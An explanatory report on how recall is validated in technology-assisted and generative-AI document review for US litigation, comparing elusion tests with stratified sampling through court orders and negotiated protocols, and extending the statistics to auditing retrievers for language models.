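| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

(Forrest's own table gives the last two totals as 640 and 530,000. Both are addition errors, but his recall figure uses the correct sum.)

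The elusion test samples only the unopened documents. The elusion rate is 40 / 2,000 = 2%, which implies about 80,000 unopened relevant documents and an estimated recall of 250,000 / 330,000 = 76%. Sampling all three groups gives an estimated recall of 225,000 / 605,000 = 37%.

Confidence intervals don't reveal the problem, because they account for chance in drawing the sample but not for relevant documents in a group that nobody sampled. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, provided its assumptions hold. The interval is about 70% to 81% for the elusion estimate and about 35% to 40% for the estimate from all three groups. Reading more unopened documents would narrow the first interval around 76% without bringing it any closer to 37%.

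The elusion estimate assumes that every accepted document is relevant and every rejected document is irrelevant. Mistakes of either kind make recall look higher than it is, but in this example mistakes in the rejected group matter much more. Correcting only that group lowers the estimate from 76% to 40%, while correcting only the accepted group lowers it to 74%.

The example makes a rather pessimistic assumption about reviewers. They accepted 225,000 of the 525,000 relevant documents they opened, or 43%, which is below both averages that Grossman and Cormack cite. If only 4% of the rejected documents were relevant, instead of 40%, sampling all three groups would give a recall of 67%. The elusion test would still give 76%, because it doesn't count the relevant documents that reviewers rejected.

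Forrest also cites an earlier comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman, Cormack and others (2024), which used 169,000 real documents from a collection of more than 300 million. In the five results he quotes, the elusion method gave recall of 94%, 89%, 40%, 67% and 91%, while sampling all the groups gave 65%, 69%, 24%, 42% and 55%. He presents these as examples of overestimation, so they may not be typical.

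### A review with 100% recall on its own test

A newer study, published by the law firm Redgrave in June 2026, gives a starker contrast. It compared two reviews of the same documents, one by people using active learning and one by a generative AI tool. Cameron's critical commentary, *Gen AI TAR*, gives many of the details. Keeling, one of the study's leaders, summarizes it in *Results Are In*, on the website of Relativity, which sells both tools.

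The collection contained 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Merely mentioning opioids or sales wasn't enough. Twenty-four reviewers spent 1,123 hours on the active-learning review.

A sample of the documents the software had set aside contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without seeing how either review had classified them, and marked 73 as relevant. The active-learning review had found 64% of these. With only 73 relevant documents, the 95% interval is wide, about 53% to 74%, but still far below 100%.

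In a passage that Forrest quotes, the Redgrave researchers write that the two figures measure different things. The 100% describes what the software set aside, while the 64% describes the whole process, including reviewers who opened relevant documents and rejected them. The software also learned from those rejections, so a mistake about one document could lower the ranking of similar ones.

That explanation is plausible, but the software may not have been quite as good as 100% suggests. Cameron describes the elusion check as the human team's. If the team coded that sample too, it could have repeated its mistakes and failed to recognize relevant documents among the unopened ones.

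In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that any recall estimate is meaningful only if the judgments behind it are independent of the review. In litigation, the same decisions often train the software, determine when it stops and validate it. Cormack and colleagues propose mixing blind assessments into the review, which they tried in a case about the accounts of a failed insurer.

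The Redgrave study also shows that a poor result can look harmless when it is reported as an elusion rate. Keeling reports a rate of 3% for everything that the active-learning review treated as irrelevant, whether reviewers had rejected it or never opened it. Judging by the other percentages, this combined pile contained about 880 of the 1,000 sampled documents, and 26 of those were relevant. Even at that low rate, the review missed more than a third of the relevant documents. "Elusion" can refer either to this combined pile or to the unopened documents alone, and only a sample of the combined pile would have caught the reviewers' wrong rejections.

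The generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of a lawyer's time. Its precision was lower, at 29% compared with 39%, so the lawyers would have had more irrelevant documents to sort through afterward. The comparison covers one collection, one team and one difficult definition of relevance.

The expert may have made mistakes as well. The researchers showed him the AI tool's reasons for 151 documents that it had marked relevant and he had not, and he changed ten of them to relevant. Cameron points out that nobody checked the documents that he had marked relevant and the tool had not, and that without a second expert it's unclear whether he had corrected mistakes or merely been persuaded by the tool. If all ten are relevant, the true recall of the human review is between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found, so the 64% figure is imprecise,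 but the result stands either way.

### The Broiler Chicken order

The protocol that lawyers usually cite for sampling all three groups comes from an antitrust case about chicken prices. Maura Grossman served as special master, an expert the court appoints to help with technical disputes. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), which Grossman also signed, applied to every party that produced documents, whether or not they used TAR.

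After a TAR review, the party draws 500 documents at random from those it accepted, 500 from those its reviewers rejected and 2,000 from those nobody opened. After a purely manual review, it draws 500 accepted and 2,500 rejected documents. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 mixed together, without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone coded it before. Mixing matters because people who know they are reading discarded documents may expect to find nothing relevant. Although the reading is blind, it is not fully independent, because the lawyer may have worked on the original review.

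The party multiplies the size of each group by the share of its sample that is relevant, then calculates:

estimated recall = relevant accepted / (relevant accepted + relevant rejected + relevant unopened)

Forrest used the same sample sizes and formula in his example. Statisticians call drawing separate samples in this way stratified sampling, and it can save much reading. A single random sample of 3,000 from his whole collection would contain about 363 relevant documents and estimate recall to within about five percentage points. The three separate samples estimate it to within about 2.6 points. A single sample would need roughly 11,000 documents to do as well.

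The separate samples also show where the missing documents are. If many are among the rejected documents, the reviewers need better instructions and may have to read that group again. If many are among the unopened ones, the review stopped too early or the software learned the wrong criteria for relevance. In a later case, Grossman offered the parties her Broiler Chicken protocol as one of two models for testing whether the plaintiffs' production had a problem and, if so, where, according to eDiscovery Today's *Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol Devised by Special Master to Assess Plaintiff Productions* (2023).

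Under the order, a recall estimate of 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review but didn't prove it. The importance and novelty of the missed documents also counted. If the rejected or unopened groups still contained a substantial number of relevant documents that were neither marginal nor duplicates, the party had to continue the review and validate again as needed.

The protocol has one large gap because it covers only the documents that remain after keywords and other filters reduce the collection. Gilbert and Grossman assumed that the parties had already established the adequacy of what remained. A relevant email that the keywords excluded belongs to none of the three groups, so it cannot lower the recall estimate. The order separately let each side challenge the other's keywords and request that some people's email go to the TAR software without keyword filtering.

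End-to-end recall counts the losses at every stage. Grossman and Cormack calculate it by multiplication in their 2020 chapter:

end-to-end recall = keyword recall × TAR recall × reviewer recall

Each factor is the share of relevant documents entering a stage that remain after it. If all three are 70%, the process finds only 34% of the relevant documents, and even if all three are 85%, it finds only 61%. A Broiler Chicken sample measures the last two factors together, so it can show a respectable 75% even if keywords had already removed half of the relevant documents, which would make end-to-end recall about 37%.

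### The Uber and Insulin Pricing rulings

Forrest says two later rulings rejected the elusion test. The Insulin Pricing ruling supports that reading, but the Uber order is less clear.

In litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the parties disagreed about how Uber should search its files. Forrest gave evidence for the plaintiffs and Grossman for Uber. Forrest writes that the court rejected a proposal by Uber to use only an elusion sample, and cites a filing from May 2024. But *Pretrial Order No. 9* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), which resolved the dispute that March, quotes Uber's proposal, in which Uber already offered to report sample results for documents it had coded relevant, documents it had coded not relevant, and unreviewed documents.

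The dispute was about who would code the sample and what would happen if recall was low. The plaintiffs won the right to code the sample's non-privileged documents themselves, without seeing Uber's decisions. They also wanted talks about further searching if recall was below 80%. The court allowed this but added that recall below 70% wouldn't necessarily mean the review was inadequate, which closely follows the wording in Broiler Chicken.

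The plaintiffs also won a firmer rule for when to stop and validate. Uber had to work down the ranking until at least two consecutive batches, totaling 1,000 or more documents, were no more than 10% relevant. This rule makes it less likely that one unlucky batch will end the review early, but it doesn't measure recall. If one document in ten is still relevant, many more relevant documents may sit just below the cutoff, and a sample is needed to estimate how many.

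The Uber order covers keywords more fully than the Broiler Chicken protocol does. The court let Uber apply keywords before TAR, over the plaintiffs' objection. It also required the parties to discuss how to sample the entire unfiltered collection so that they could estimate end-to-end recall. The order set no sample size.

eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes the April 2025 Insulin Pricing ruling, which concerned Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription drug benefits. Express Scripts planned to use the recall formulas from Broiler Chicken but exclude documents that had been through its quality-control review. The plaintiffs wanted samples from everything subject to TAR. Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh agreed because the exclusion could make the recall figures "opaque and potentially unreliable". She ordered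 Express Scripts to follow the Broiler Chicken process and sample the full set of documents.

The parties therefore agreed on the formula but disputed which documents could enter the sample. That choice can change the result more than the sample's size can. If a party reviews some documents with extra care and then leaves them out of the sample, it is no longer measuring the same process, and the other side can't tell from the final percentage whether the omission raised or lowered it.

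Singh sided with Express Scripts on several other points. She declined to set a stopping point in advance and accepted the company's commitment to aim for at least 70% recall. In a passage Forrest quotes, she also wrote that she was reluctant to impose validation methods on the party doing the search and that her decision rested on a limited record. The ruling is therefore a good precedent for sampling every group, but it doesn't ban elusion tests in general.

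Other courts have accepted elusion tests. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite a 2018 decision in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* and a 2023 decision in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* that describe the test as a way to validate a production. Both come from the same federal district as the Broiler Chicken order. How to validate TAR was still an open question in July 2026. In litigation involving Zelis, a healthcare payments company, the *Joint Status Report* (2026) lists it among the issues on which the two sides had submitted competing protocols.

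### The case for the cheaper test

US law requires a party to make a reasonable search, not to find everything, and the cost has to be in proportion to what is at stake, as Oard and Webber explain. Under the federal rules, a court also considers the importance of the issues, each side's resources and access to information, and whether the burden of a request outweighs its likely benefit. Ahmadia and colleagues mention a case in which handling 322,524 electronic documents cost about $792,000. Reading extra documents only for validation adds to such costs.

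Oard and Webber collected average review speeds of about 15 to 60 documents an hour. At those speeds, reviewing a sample of 3,000 would take between 50 and 200 hours. That is a minor expense in a dispute over millions of documents, but in a small case with 10,000 documents, a party would have to read nearly a third of the collection again. The Broiler Chicken order allowed for this by letting a party object that the sample sizes were disproportionate.

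Lilith Bat-Leah, who works for the e-discovery company Epiq, makes the statistical case for elusion tests in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. The main difficulty is low richness, meaning that only a small proportion of the collection is relevant. Only the relevant documents in a random sample of the whole collection help estimate recall, so when they are rare, most of the reading is wasted. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy* puts the usual sample size required at about 400 divided by the richness, which is 40,000 documents at a richness of 1%.

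An elusion test avoids this because it uses every document in the sample to estimate the share that are relevant, then calculates recall from that share and the known number of accepted documents. Bat-Leah's example has 150,000 documents, of which reviewers accepted 4,000, rejected 46,000 and never opened 100,000. For recall to be at least 75%, no more than 1,333 of the unopened documents can be relevant, an elusion rate of 1.33%. She calculates that a sample of 1,078 unopened documents can confirm a rate below that if no more than seven are relevant. If three are relevant, recall is between 83% and 99%. Measuring recall to within five percentage points from a sample of the whole collection would take about 5,000 documents.

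She also warns against choosing a sample size by habit. A common setting, 95% confidence with a 5% margin of error, calls for 383 documents here. If five of them are relevant, between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents remain unopened. If reviewers had accepted 30,000 documents, recall would be at least 91%. With 4,000 accepted, it could be anywhere from 57% to 91%. The 5% margin of error applies to the elusion rate, and the uncertainty about recall can be much larger.

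But Bat-Leah's calculations assume that the reviewers coded every document correctly, and her example is very sensitive to coding errors. With three relevant documents in the sample of 1,078, the best single estimate of recall is about 93%. If 2% of the 46,000 rejected documents were relevant, recall would be 77%. If 5% were, it would be 61%, well below her target, and the elusion test would still give an estimate of 93%.

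The elusion test is therefore a reasonable check on the software when there is separate evidence that the reviewers were accurate. It can also serve as a first test that takes little work. A high elusion rate is a bad sign for recall however accurate the reviewers were, since any relevant documents they wrongly rejected lower recall further. A low rate suggests only that few of the unopened documents are relevant.

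Fixing the main weakness also doesn't require the full Broiler Chicken sample. In Forrest's example, adding 500 rejected documents to the 2,000 unopened ones would increase the reading by 25% and lower estimated recall from 76% to 40%, close to the 37% from all three groups. In Bat-Leah's example, if the reviewers' error rate was 2%, 500 rejected documents would contain about ten relevant ones, enough to show that the assumption of perfect coding was wrong. Someone other than the original reviewers would have to read the rejected and unopened documents, mixed together in random order.

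## Review protocols negotiated between opposing parties

Lawyers try to agree on how a review will be tested before it starts, because a party that has already paid for a review will resist repeating it if a sample shows that it missed too much. They set out the tests in a validation protocol, which can be an agreement or a court order, such as the Broiler Chicken order. The protocol fixes how a party will search its files, how it will test the result and what it must do if the test fails. Newer protocols also cover generative AI tools, which read each document and decide from written instructions whether it is relevant.

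### What there is to settle

The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) is a template that parties can adapt. It starts with the documents that the searching party has collected as possibly relevant. The party may remove duplicates and any emails that a later message repeats in full. If it also wants to exclude documents that contain none of its search terms, it has to test that filter.

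To test the filter, reviewers read a random sample of 400 documents that it keeps and 6,000 that it excludes, mixed together and unlabeled. The party then estimates how many relevant documents are in each pile. The filter passes if the estimate for the excluded pile is no more than a tenth of the estimate for the kept pile. But if even one relevant document in the excluded sample is important to the case and contains information missing from the kept documents, the party must change the filter or stop using it.

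A sample of 6,000 gives a much tighter limit on how many relevant documents were missed than a sample of a few hundred. EDRM's *Privilege Logs, Null Sets, Search Strings, and Number of Custodians* (2025) describes an order in a case against Meta that called for 95% confidence with a 5% margin of error, which requires a sample of about 385 documents. Suppose the excluded pile holds a million documents and the reviewers find nothing relevant in their sample. At 95% confidence, the pile could still contain as many as 7,800 or so relevant documents if they read 385, but only about 500 if they read 6,000.

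After filtering, people, software or both review the remaining documents. Under the template, the searching party describes its methods in general terms and names the people accountable for the results. It doesn't have to hand over the documents it used to train the software. The other side may supply up to 500 examples of its own, and the searching party has to say whether it used them.

A second blind sample of 400 documents that the review accepted and 3,400 that it didn't then tests the review. As in the Broiler Chicken order, the documents not accepted include both rejected and unopened ones. Under the template, recall of 75% or more is good evidence that the review worked.

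A filter that barely passes keeps 91% of the relevant documents, and a review that barely passes finds 75% of those, so the whole process could meet both thresholds with a recall of 68%. The two samples total 10,200 documents, which would take 170 to 680 hours to read at the speeds that Oard and Webber collected. At the end of each test, the searching party gives the other side the counts and copies of the relevant documents in the samples, except legally privileged ones.

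### From Da Silva Moore to generative AI

Courts began to deal with these questions in 2012, when Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck approved the use of TAR in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, the first judicial opinion to do so. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) quotes his assurance that lawyers no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig". According to *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026), he also saw a need for transparency about what went on inside the "black box". Three years later, in another case, Peck wrote that courts were split over how much transparency to require when the parties didn't agree on it.

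The parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion. They also disagreed over sample size. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a 2% margin of error, which takes about 3,400 documents, and OpenAI wanted 95% with a 5% margin, which takes about 385. According to the law firm Sidley, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman adopted neither proposal in his 2024 ruling. He required each side to disclose its search terms, its testing method and its end-to-end recall. He gave the requesting side no say over the search terms because he expected its involvement to cause delays.

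In *EEOC v. Tesla*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and Tesla submitted a proposed *Second Stipulated Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that mentioned generative AI by name. Tesla had said it might narrow its files with search terms and then apply TAR or generative AI. If either side used such a tool instead of lawyers to judge relevance, the two sides would have to try to agree on a statistically sound way to measure recall. The side using the tool would also have to disclose enough for the other to negotiate "on an informed basis".

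The Tesla protocol left the method and measures of effectiveness to those talks, but it barred a party from withholding a document it knew to be relevant just because its search had missed it.

### The Cerebras agreement

The most detailed protocol comes from *James v. Cerebras*, in which authors accuse the chip maker Cerebras of training language models on pirated books. The two sides negotiated the protocol, and Illman approved it in early July 2026. In *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, the discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger calls it the first she has seen that treats generative AI review as a separate category.

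A party that uses AI to judge relevance has to disclose which models and versions it uses and where they run. It also has to hand over all its prompts, and if it changes one, it must send a marked-up copy within three business days. It may withhold a truly proprietary prompt, but must log it and let the opposing lawyers inspect it. Twigger expects the deadline to be hard to meet because people revise prompts so often. She also wonders whether the party will have to document every update a vendor makes to a model.

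Other terms cover documents the AI never reads. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More*, the party must disclose any filtering it did beforehand. It must also list the file types it kept from the AI, such as images, spreadsheets and badly scanned pages, and explain how it will review them instead. With a similar list, users of a retrieval system would know about the charts its software can't parse.

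Once the AI has sorted the documents, the searching party draws a random sample from those it discarded, at 95% confidence with a 2% margin of error. That takes about 2,400 documents, six times as many as a 5% margin would. The party then reports richness, recall, precision and elusion. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* quotes the order as requiring that elusion "shall not exceed 3%". If elusion is higher, Twigger explains, the parties must confer and the searching party must take corrective measures.

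### What a 3% cap allows

The 3% limit can be very lenient in a large collection, although Twigger calls it "pretty aggressive". Suppose the AI discards 1,000,000 documents and the party produces 10,000 relevant documents. At an elusion rate of 3%, 30,000 of the discarded documents are relevant, so recall is 10,000 / 40,000 = 25%. The table shows the elusion rates needed for higher recall.

| Elusion rate | Relevant documents discarded | Recall |
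|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30,000 | 25% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.33% | 3,333 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |

With a million discarded documents, a 3% cap ensures 75% recall only if the party produces at least 90,000 relevant ones. In such a collection, about one document in nine would be relevant. If less than 3% of a collection is relevant, an AI tool could discard everything and stay under the cap. The human review in the Redgrave study, which missed more than a third of the relevant documents, would also have met the cap.

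Lowering the cap to 0.33% would fix the arithmetic in this example but make the test much less certain. A sample of 2,400 discarded documents would then contain about eight relevant ones, a count so small that it is consistent with recall anywhere from 60% to 87%. A party would need a much larger sample to show that it had met the cap.

The requirement to report recall helps because the plaintiffs in the example would see the 25% figure and could complain to the judge. But in Twigger's account, only elusion above 3% triggers the duty to confer and correct, so the plaintiffs would have to argue that a review within the agreed limit was still inadequate. Their case would be stronger if the protocol had set a minimum recall, as the template does.

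### Filtering before the AI reads anything

The plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn Premium subscribers who accuse the company of monopolization, had a much weaker agreement. According to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the parties negotiated their protocol in 2023, and on this subject it required only that a party disclose any plan to filter out irrelevant documents with TAR.

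LinkedIn planned to search the files of 19 employees in two steps. It first applied 25 search strings, which left 204,444 documents. Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, would then make the final relevance decisions. The tool needed no training set, and people would check samples from each category it assigned.

The plaintiffs objected to the first step because a relevant document that matched none of the strings would never reach the AI. (A reranker has the same limitation.) They asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to ban the search strings and make LinkedIn run the tool on all the files.

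Beeler refused in an order she signed on June 30, 2026, about a week before the Cerebras protocol. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that any string was too narrow, and they had raised no concerns when LinkedIn disclosed the list in May. Other courts had allowed parties to apply search terms before TAR. She also considered the burden on LinkedIn. The files of just two employees came to about 800 gigabytes, and LinkedIn would have had to feed several terabytes into the tool for all 19.

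She did order the parties to discuss the search strings within 21 days, and she allowed the plaintiffs to return to court if the two sides couldn't agree on changes. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reported finding no further order on the strings as of early August.

The burden argument is convincing, though it may weaken as AI review gets cheaper. In Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both placed AI review in a lower per-document price band than on-site attorney review. But Beeler also counted the costs of processing and hosting the files, which a cheaper AI tool may not reduce.

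However, a party can test a filter without running the AI on everything. LinkedIn's quality checks covered only documents that had matched a search string, so they couldn't show what the strings had excluded. Lawyers could instead read a few thousand of the unmatched documents. Under the Cerebras protocol, a party that wants to combine search terms with AI has to disclose the plan, compare the number of documents with and without the extra filter, and let the other side sample what the filter excluded.

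### The argument over disclosure

The LinkedIn plaintiffs also asked how well the AI performed. Their list, which Favro reproduces in *“Search, Forward” with AI*, included recall, precision and elusion with 95% confidence intervals. They also asked what had happened to files the tool couldn't analyze, and whether the people checking its decisions could see its predictions, since that might influence them.

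Beeler denied this request too. LinkedIn had met the disclosure terms of the protocol, and the plaintiffs were seeking "discovery on discovery", which examines how the other side searched rather than the facts of the case. Courts generally allow that only if the requesting party identifies a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents left for the AI to review, 204,444, which by itself doesn't show that anything is missing.

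It makes sense to leave the search to the party that holds the documents, because that party knows its own files and systems and pays for the work. The Future Society and IEEE say parties that adopt TAR can face long negotiations over demands that nobody would make of a manual review, which discourages them from using a better method. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) defends the ruling on similar grounds, arguing that generative AI is just another tool in a process that courts already know.

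Lawyers may also object to disclosing their prompts, which can be as detailed as the instructions they write for human reviewers. Courts usually let lawyers keep those instructions private as work product, meaning material prepared for a case. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat prompts the same way, though they note that courts may still require some disclosure.

But the requesting side can hardly identify a deficiency in documents it has never seen. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the searching party has the data to measure elusion. The article suggests that requesting parties compare a production with documents from other sources and look for missing people and email threads. Those checks can expose large gaps, but they probably won't reveal that an AI tool has misread one kind of document throughout the collection.

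The cost argument is also weaker for performance figures than for terabytes of extra files. LinkedIn already had people checking samples, so it could have reported at least some results without much extra reading. A better objection to reporting them is that each figure could start another dispute.

In *FTC v. Uber*, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the same district took a different approach on July 2, two days after Beeler signed her order. Uber's reviewers had marked about 10% of documents relevant. The Federal Trade Commission thought they were defining relevance too narrowly, while Uber attributed the rate to its broad search terms. Hixson saw "no real way to answer that question without data", according to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026). He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that reviewers had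 marked irrelevant in its first training set.

Uber argued that these documents were work product because they would reveal how its lawyers thought. Hixson replied that the same reasoning would protect the relevant documents too, so no review would ever lead to a production. But he refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because Uber's deadline was 11 days away.

A sample of 300 discarded documents is small but informative. If 5% of the discarded documents were relevant, the sample would contain about 15 relevant ones, and if it contained none, the true rate would probably be below 1%. The sample also lets the opposing side apply its own definition of relevance. When the same lawyers write the AI's prompt and code the validation sample, they may apply the same narrow definition to both, which would make recall look better than it is. Seeing the prompt could help the other side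 notice this before the review begins, but they would need to see discarded documents to learn what the definition excluded.

The Cerebras and LinkedIn orders don't really conflict, although ACEDS presents them as opposite approaches to AI review. Illman approved an agreement, while Beeler declined to impose duties that the parties hadn't agreed to. The Uber order is better evidence that a requesting party can sometimes get a sample without negotiating for it.

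### Why the parties bargain

The federal rules did not require Cerebras to disclose its prompts or its elusion rate, and Twigger says she would never have agreed to such terms. Her best explanation is that Cerebras's lawyers had learned from OpenAI's experience. Their firm also defends OpenAI in similar copyright cases, where it fought over these questions and, she says, mostly lost. A detailed agreement at the start may have looked cheaper than arguing each point before a judge.

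This reasoning depends on the pressure of litigation. Cerebras faces an adversary who wants the missing documents and has experienced lawyers to look for them. A judge can settle disputes and punish a party that violates the order. Above all, each side has a legal duty to produce relevant documents, and a lawyer must certify that the response rests on a reasonable inquiry, even when software reviewed the documents. Without that duty, a party that searched badly would have little reason to search again. Twigger thinks that even with the duty, only well-funded parties could carry out a protocol like this one.

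A protocol about document production may not cover the receiving side's use of AI to select documents. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, the foundation's expert on the history of climate science and her research assistant used a generative AI tool to pick potentially relevant documents out of the defendants' productions (Mayer Brown, 2026). In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to hand over the prompts. The foundation objected, arguing among other things that the prompts didn't exist, and the district court put the order on hold, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026).

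A district judge has since ruled on the question, in what appears to be the same case. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that the judge treated prompts used to choose an expert's documents as part of the basis for the expert's opinions. By then, full disclosure was impossible because nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. The Cerebras protocol guards against this by requiring the party using AI to log its prompt versions.

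## How many passages must be sampled to certify a retriever

Lawyers usually set the size of a validation sample by bargaining or habit, and read anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand documents. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) calculated how many an auditor must read to prove that a search missed little. They treat document review in litigation and retrieval for a language model as the same statistical problem. In both, a filter discards some items, and no later step can recover any relevant ones among them. For a retriever, each item is a question paired with a passage, and the pair is relevant if the passage contains evidence needed to answer the question.

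The proof is a certificate, an upper limit on what the search missed. The method that produces it must set the limit too low no more than, say, 5% of the time, whatever the excluded passages contain. An auditor who makes assumptions about those passages can read fewer of them, but then the guarantee holds only if the assumptions are true.

### Why the retrieved passages can't settle the question

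An auditor who reads every passage a retriever returned, but none that it excluded, cannot set a useful upper limit on how many relevant passages were excluded. The returned passages and their labels could be the same whether none of the excluded passages are relevant or all of them are. The auditor would have to report the same limit in both cases, so a valid limit must allow for every excluded passage being relevant, which was known to be possible before the audit.

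This proof applies to every method that labels only retrieved passages, even one that also uses unlimited unlabeled text. It also explains why other statistical guarantees for retrieval-augmented models cover only the retrieved passages. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) presents a method that lists the retrieved passages that support a claim and those that contradict it. Jenkins and Cardei calibrate the method on claims with known evidence, so that each list contains at least one correct passage at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee assumes that the search returned a correct passage. If it didn't, they write, "no calibration procedure can recover the missing evidence". In a small live test, the method reached verdicts from passages that weren't evidence.

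Test collections have a similar weakness, because their makers usually label only passages that some search ranked highly. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) describes a collection built from 63,650 chunks of maternal-health guidelines and 3,185 questions. A language model first labeled the top ten chunks from each of three retrievers. A later check of the top 20 chunks from five retrievers, on 100 questions, showed that the first round had found only about half of the relevant chunks known by then.

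Ren widened the labeling accordingly and reports that the wider search captures about 99% of the known relevant chunks. But most of those known chunks came from that same search, so the figure could hardly have been much lower. Chunks that no retriever ranked in its top 20 still count as irrelevant, although nobody has labeled them. Such gaps can be large. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) describes adding 116,622 labels to parts of widely used test collections and finding 29,824 relevant passages that the collections had treated as irrelevant.

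### What a sample with no hits proves

The auditor therefore has to sample the excluded pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measure a search's failures by its missed mass, the share of all items that are both relevant and excluded:

missed mass = excluded share × elusion rate

Software can count the excluded share without anyone reading a passage, so the auditor needs labels only for the elusion rate. If that rate is e, a random sample of n excluded passages contains nothing relevant with probability (1 − e)^n. When the auditor finds nothing, the limit is the rate at which such a result would have had probability a, the allowed error:

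limit on elusion rate = 1 − a^(1/n)

If 59 sampled passages are labeled and none is relevant, we can say with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is at most 5%. Showing that it is at most 1% takes 299 passages with none relevant, and 0.5% takes 598, so halving the limit roughly doubles the number of passages to read.

Suppose a retriever returns 50 passages from a corpus of 1,000,050, for a question with 20 relevant passages. The auditor reads 300 of the 1,000,000 excluded passages and finds nothing relevant. The limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, which allows about 9,900 missed passages. Even if the retriever had found all 20 relevant passages, the auditor could guarantee a recall of only 20 / 9,920, or 0.2%.

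Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample with no hits can make recall look perfect. Even the larger samples customary in litigation are too small here. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes an "odd fixation" among e-discovery specialists on samples of 2,399 documents, about as many as the Cerebras protocol calls for. A sample of that size with no hits would still be consistent with about 1,250 missed passages.

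A low missed mass can hide poor recall, just as a low elusion rate can. In the retriever example, only 0.002% of the corpus is relevant, so a missed mass of 0.001% lowers recall to 50%.

### An audit that succeeds

To certify recall, the auditor also needs to know how many relevant items the search found. If there are too many retrieved items to read, a second sample can provide a lower limit:

recall ≥ lower limit on relevant items found / (lower limit on relevant items found + upper limit on relevant items missed)

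The errors of the two samples add up, so each can have an allowed error of 2.5% if the auditor wants 95% confidence overall.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari illustrate this with an invented corpus of 100,000 sentences. A filter keeps 30,000 for review and excludes the other 70,000. The auditor reads 500 of the kept sentences and finds 100 relevant, which proves that the filter kept at least 4,983 relevant sentences. The auditor then reads 300 of the excluded sentences. The table shows how the result depends on this second sample. Its recall figures for one and two hits are calculated from the paper's limits.

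| Relevant sentences among the 300 excluded ones | Most that the filter can have missed | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | 85% |
| 1 | 1,287 | 79% |
| 2 | 1,668 | 75% |

With 800 labels, the auditor can guarantee a recall of at least 85%, though finding a single relevant sentence among the excluded ones would lower that by six points. The guarantee is this high because the filter keeps so many sentences that the upper limit of 853 missed is small compared with the 4,983 found. For the retriever, the upper limit is 9,900 missed, compared with only 20 found.

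Sampling only the excluded pool also saves some labels in this example. The auditor would need 431 labels instead of 300 to get the same limit on missed mass from a sample of the whole corpus, because 30% of them would go to sentences the filter had kept. The saving nearly disappears for a retriever, because it excludes almost everything.

### The fewest labels that can work

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method of choosing passages can do much better than random sampling if its guarantee has to hold whatever the corpus contains.

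Suppose an audit reads a small part of the excluded pool, finds nothing relevant and passes the retriever. Now pick m excluded passages at random and make them relevant. If the audit reads few passages, it will probably read none of these m. It then sees exactly what it saw before and passes the retriever again, this time wrongly. To keep such errors rare, it has to read enough passages to have a good chance of hitting one of the m:

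average number of labels ≥ (1 − a − b) × N / m

N is the size of the excluded pool, a is the allowed chance of passing a retriever that missed m or more passages, and b is the allowed chance of failing one that missed nothing. The table sets a and b at 5% and N at 1,000,000. Its middle column shows how large a simple random sample must be for the retriever to pass if the sample contains no hits. The paper gives this size as N × (1 − a^(1/m)).

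| Misses to rule out | Labels in a random sample with no hits | Minimum for any method, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 300 | 90 |
| 1,000 or more | 3,000 | 900 |
| 100 or more | 29,500 | 9,000 |
| 10 or more | 259,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 or more | 950,000 | 900,000 |

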